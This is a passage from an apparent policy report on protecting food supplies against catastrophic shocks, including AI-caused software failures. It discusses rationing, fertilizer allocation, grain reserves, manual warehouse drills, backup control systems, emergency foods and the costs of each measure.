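Prices are a problem even in much milder cases. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) consider it technically straightforward to absorb a 10 percent loss of food by wasting less and diverting feed and biofuel crops to people. But they warn that prices could rise beyond what poor people can pay, and cite an earlier estimate by Denkenberger and others that such a loss could kill 500 million people. That number is speculative, since no recent shock has been nearly as large, but the warning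 about prices is sound because livestock farmers can outbid the poorest families for maize.

### Rationing and fertilizer savings

Rationing would make every other buffer last longer. If people ate a fifth less grain, they would save about 280 million tonnes a year, extending the 7 months in the table to more than 10. The world's average food supply could fall by 22 percent before reaching the level the IPC treats as adequate. The real margin is smaller, because the average includes food that people throw away.

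A government can print ration cards in days, but it also needs a list of recipients and control of enough food to honor the cards. Cuba had both in the 1990s. In a country where most people buy from street traders, officials would probably find it easier to hand out free flour than to police every sale.

Phosphate left in the soil could carry many fields through a season, but nitrogen would run short sooner. Saving nitrogen on heavily fertilized land would help more than cutting every farm's use by the same percentage. In the wheat example used for the Hormuz closure, two farmers with one hectare each might use 200 and 50 kilograms of nitrogen and have to give up 100 kilograms between them. If each cuts 40 percent, they lose a total of 1.28 tonnes of grain. If the heavy user gives up all 100 kilograms, they lose 1.00 tonne.

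This saving costs almost nothing if both fields are in the same country and the government can decide who gets fertilizer. If the heavy user is in China and the light user is in Malawi, someone has to pay for the fertilizer and ship it before planting.

Subsidies can help poor farmers compete for scarce fertilizer, but they can also drive local dealers out of business if the government delivers the fertilizer itself. IFDC's *When Fertilizer Disruptions Reach the Farm* describes a proposal from African fertilizer companies for electronic vouchers that farmers would spend at private shops. A government worried about software failures would need a paper version too.

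### Other suppliers and larger reserves

When a supplier fails, importers usually buy from another. That worked for many during the Black Sea blockades, though a new cargo can take a month or more to arrive. In May, USDA projected that the main wheat exporters outside Russia and Ukraine would end the season with 47 million tonnes in stock, equal to 83 days of world wheat imports, though they would want to keep some of it for themselves. IFDC counts alternative suppliers and grain stocks among the reasons the 2026 fertilizer shock need not cause a worldwide food shortage.

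An August 2026 study tested whether countries that depend on imports could protect themselves with larger reserves or a different choice of suppliers. Zhu, Rulli and Zhou (2026), in *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants of economies' food supply robustness*, built a food-shock model from 2023 data on wheat, rice, maize and soybeans. It works like this:

1. One major producer loses part of its harvest, up to 1 percent of the world's production.
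2. It draws on its stocks, but only a fifth of them are usable.
3. Its people absorb a tenth of the remaining loss by consuming less.
4. It passes on the rest by exporting less and importing more. Countries that this leaves short go through the same steps, and no country that is short may increase its exports to help others.

The researchers repeated this for every major producer and defined each country's robustness as the average share of its normal supply that it kept. Countries that relied heavily on imports did worst, and those that grew a lot of food per person did best. Wheat supplies held up best and soybean supplies worst. North Korea ranked first overall because it trades so little, so people in a country that is robust by this measure can still go hungry.

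Zhu and colleagues then tried two changes for the fifth of countries most dependent on imports. One increased their stocks by 20 percent and gave a small reserve to countries with none. The other moved their purchases a tenth of the way toward a pattern that favored big producers and exporters. Both changes brought modest gains for wheat and for the four crops combined, and some of the benefit went to other countries, especially in Africa, partly because a country that can use its own stocks leaves more grain for others to buy.

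The results for individual crops were less encouraging. For rice, changing suppliers helped more than extra stocks. For maize and soybeans, changing suppliers did little and made some vulnerable countries worse off, possibly because it concentrated purchases on a few exporters that already dominated the trade. Larger stocks of these two crops helped some vulnerable countries but brought no broad improvement.

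The study is weak evidence against large reserves because the reserves it tested were small. A country with 60 days of grain that increases its stocks by 20 percent gains 12 days, of which only 2.4 are usable in the model. The largest shock it tested was also 35 to 48 times smaller than the harvest losses in the calculation above. The study gives better reason to doubt that an importer becomes safer just by switching to bigger suppliers.

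If only a fifth of the world's 980 million tonnes of grain stocks were usable, they would cover 24 days of use instead of 120. After a 48 percent harvest loss, with half the feed diverted, they would last less than 3 months instead of 14. The usable share is unknown and would depend on the crisis. Governments could release more in an emergency, but mills and ports always need some grain to keep running.

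### Manual fallback and separate controls

Switching to manual work helps most where the work is simple and a software failure doesn't damage anything. Food distributors and relief agencies can keep some food moving by hand, but an ammonia plant can't run without a control system, so fertilizer companies need a second one.

Practice would make warehouses better at working without software, at a fairly low cost. The wholesaler UNFI, for example, sells about $86 million of goods a day. If each of its warehouses practiced for one day twice a year, and managed half its usual output on those days, the company would delay about $86 million of sales, or 0.3 percent of its yearly total. Most customers would get those goods later. Warehouses would also need recent stock lists on paper, a short list of essential foods and a way to contact drivers without the usual system.

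These drills would test only one company at a time. Governments could rehearse a shared failure by having several distributors in one region run them on the same day, with enough warning for shops to stock up.

A separate control system protects a factory or port if a failure of the main software can't spread to it. The older controls at ENEOS's chemical plant offer part of this protection. Two systems from the same supplier could share a fault, so the best protection is to use different suppliers, which means paying for two sets of equipment and training. A second system is much easier to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, which might have to shut down during the work.

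### Emergency foods

Researchers have proposed several foods that people could make if ordinary farming failed. Denkenberger and colleagues believe these could together provide everyone's calories several times over after a catastrophe that blocked sunlight, such as a nuclear war. They caution that this would require most industry to keep working.

| Food | How people would make it | What limits it |
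|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | Grow it on ropes in the sea, then dry it | Its iodine makes large amounts unsafe to eat |
| Sugar from wood fiber | Break down the fiber in converted paper mills or similar factories | It needs factories and has no protein or vitamins |
| Single-cell protein | Grow bacteria on natural gas or hydrogen, then dry them into a powder | It needs factories, electricity and a source of nitrogen |

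Single-cell protein would be of limited use if AI failures stopped the world's fertilizer plants, because the bacteria usually need the ammonia those plants make. But they waste less nitrogen than crops do, so a government with a little ammonia left might get more protein from bacteria than from wheat. Wood sugar would suit this case better because it needs little nitrogen. If electricity failed everywhere, neither would be practical on a large scale, and coastal communities would have to grow seaweed with the boats and rope they had.

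Seaweed grows fast enough to provide food within months, but only where people have seed stock and know how to farm it. Converting enough factories to make sugar or protein would probably take a year or more, and stored grain and diverted feed would have to keep people alive until then. These foods are a promising subject for research, but they are not yet a usable buffer because no country makes enough of any of them to replace a significant part of its grain.

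### What the measures cost

The costs below are rough. The research figures come from Denkenberger and colleagues, and the rest are inferences from the examples in this section.

| Measure | Cost | How soon it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Practicing manual working | About 0.3% of a distributor's yearly sales delayed, plus staff time | Months |
| Separate control systems | High for old plants, lower for new ones | Years, though many plants have part of this already |
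| Agreements to keep exports open | Very little until a crisis | Months to years of negotiation |
| Plans to divert feed and ethanol grain | Little to prepare, but heavy losses for farmers when used | Months |
| One more month of wheat for Nigeria | About $150 million, plus perhaps $15 million a year for storage | A year or two, or longer if it needs new silos |
| Planning and research on emergency foods | $10 million to $190 million in total | Years |

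Practicing manual operations looks like the best value for protecting cities from a software failure, because it is cheap and addresses the buffer that would run out first. It would not help farmers who lack fertilizer.

An agreement to keep exports open would be most useful in a crisis like the rice panic of 2007 and 2008. World trade rules discourage export bans but let governments impose them temporarily to relieve critical shortages. In 2022, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid. A broader promise could prevent panic after a false report or a brief port failure. It would be less likely to survive a 35 percent harvest loss, when most exporters would want to keep their whole crop.

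Reliable figures on stocks can also prevent panic, but they depend on a few agencies. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), run by ten international organizations, publishes a monthly assessment of wheat, maize, rice and soybean supplies. AMIS's *Market Monitor* (2025) noted in December that several reports essential for market transparency had resumed after a shutdown. If AI systems supplied more of the figures, governments would need a way to check them against the grain actually in warehouses.

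AMIS also reported renewed interest in managing the supply of commodities, which can include government stocks. Many economists are wary of such stocks because grain spoils, silos cost money and officials can sell reserves to favored buyers. A government that buys in a tight market also pushes up prices for everyone else, as the Philippines did with rice in 2008. Private traders may also store less if they expect the government to sell cheap grain whenever prices rise. The country would then pay for a public reserve without gaining much total storage.

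There are good reasons to avoid enormous reserves. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive and would leave millions more people malnourished if governments did it quickly. To store five years' worth of the grain people eat, the world would have to set aside about 670 million tonnes, or 22 percent of the harvest, every year for a decade.

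The case for a modest reserve is stronger in a country like Nigeria, which has less than a month of wheat at the end of the season. Private traders have little reason to store grain for a rare disaster, because they expect the government to cap prices or seize their stocks when one comes. A government can limit the harm to markets by buying after good harvests and publishing in advance the conditions under which it will sell. It also has to replace old grain regularly and keep some of the reserve near the people who would need it if trucks stopped running.
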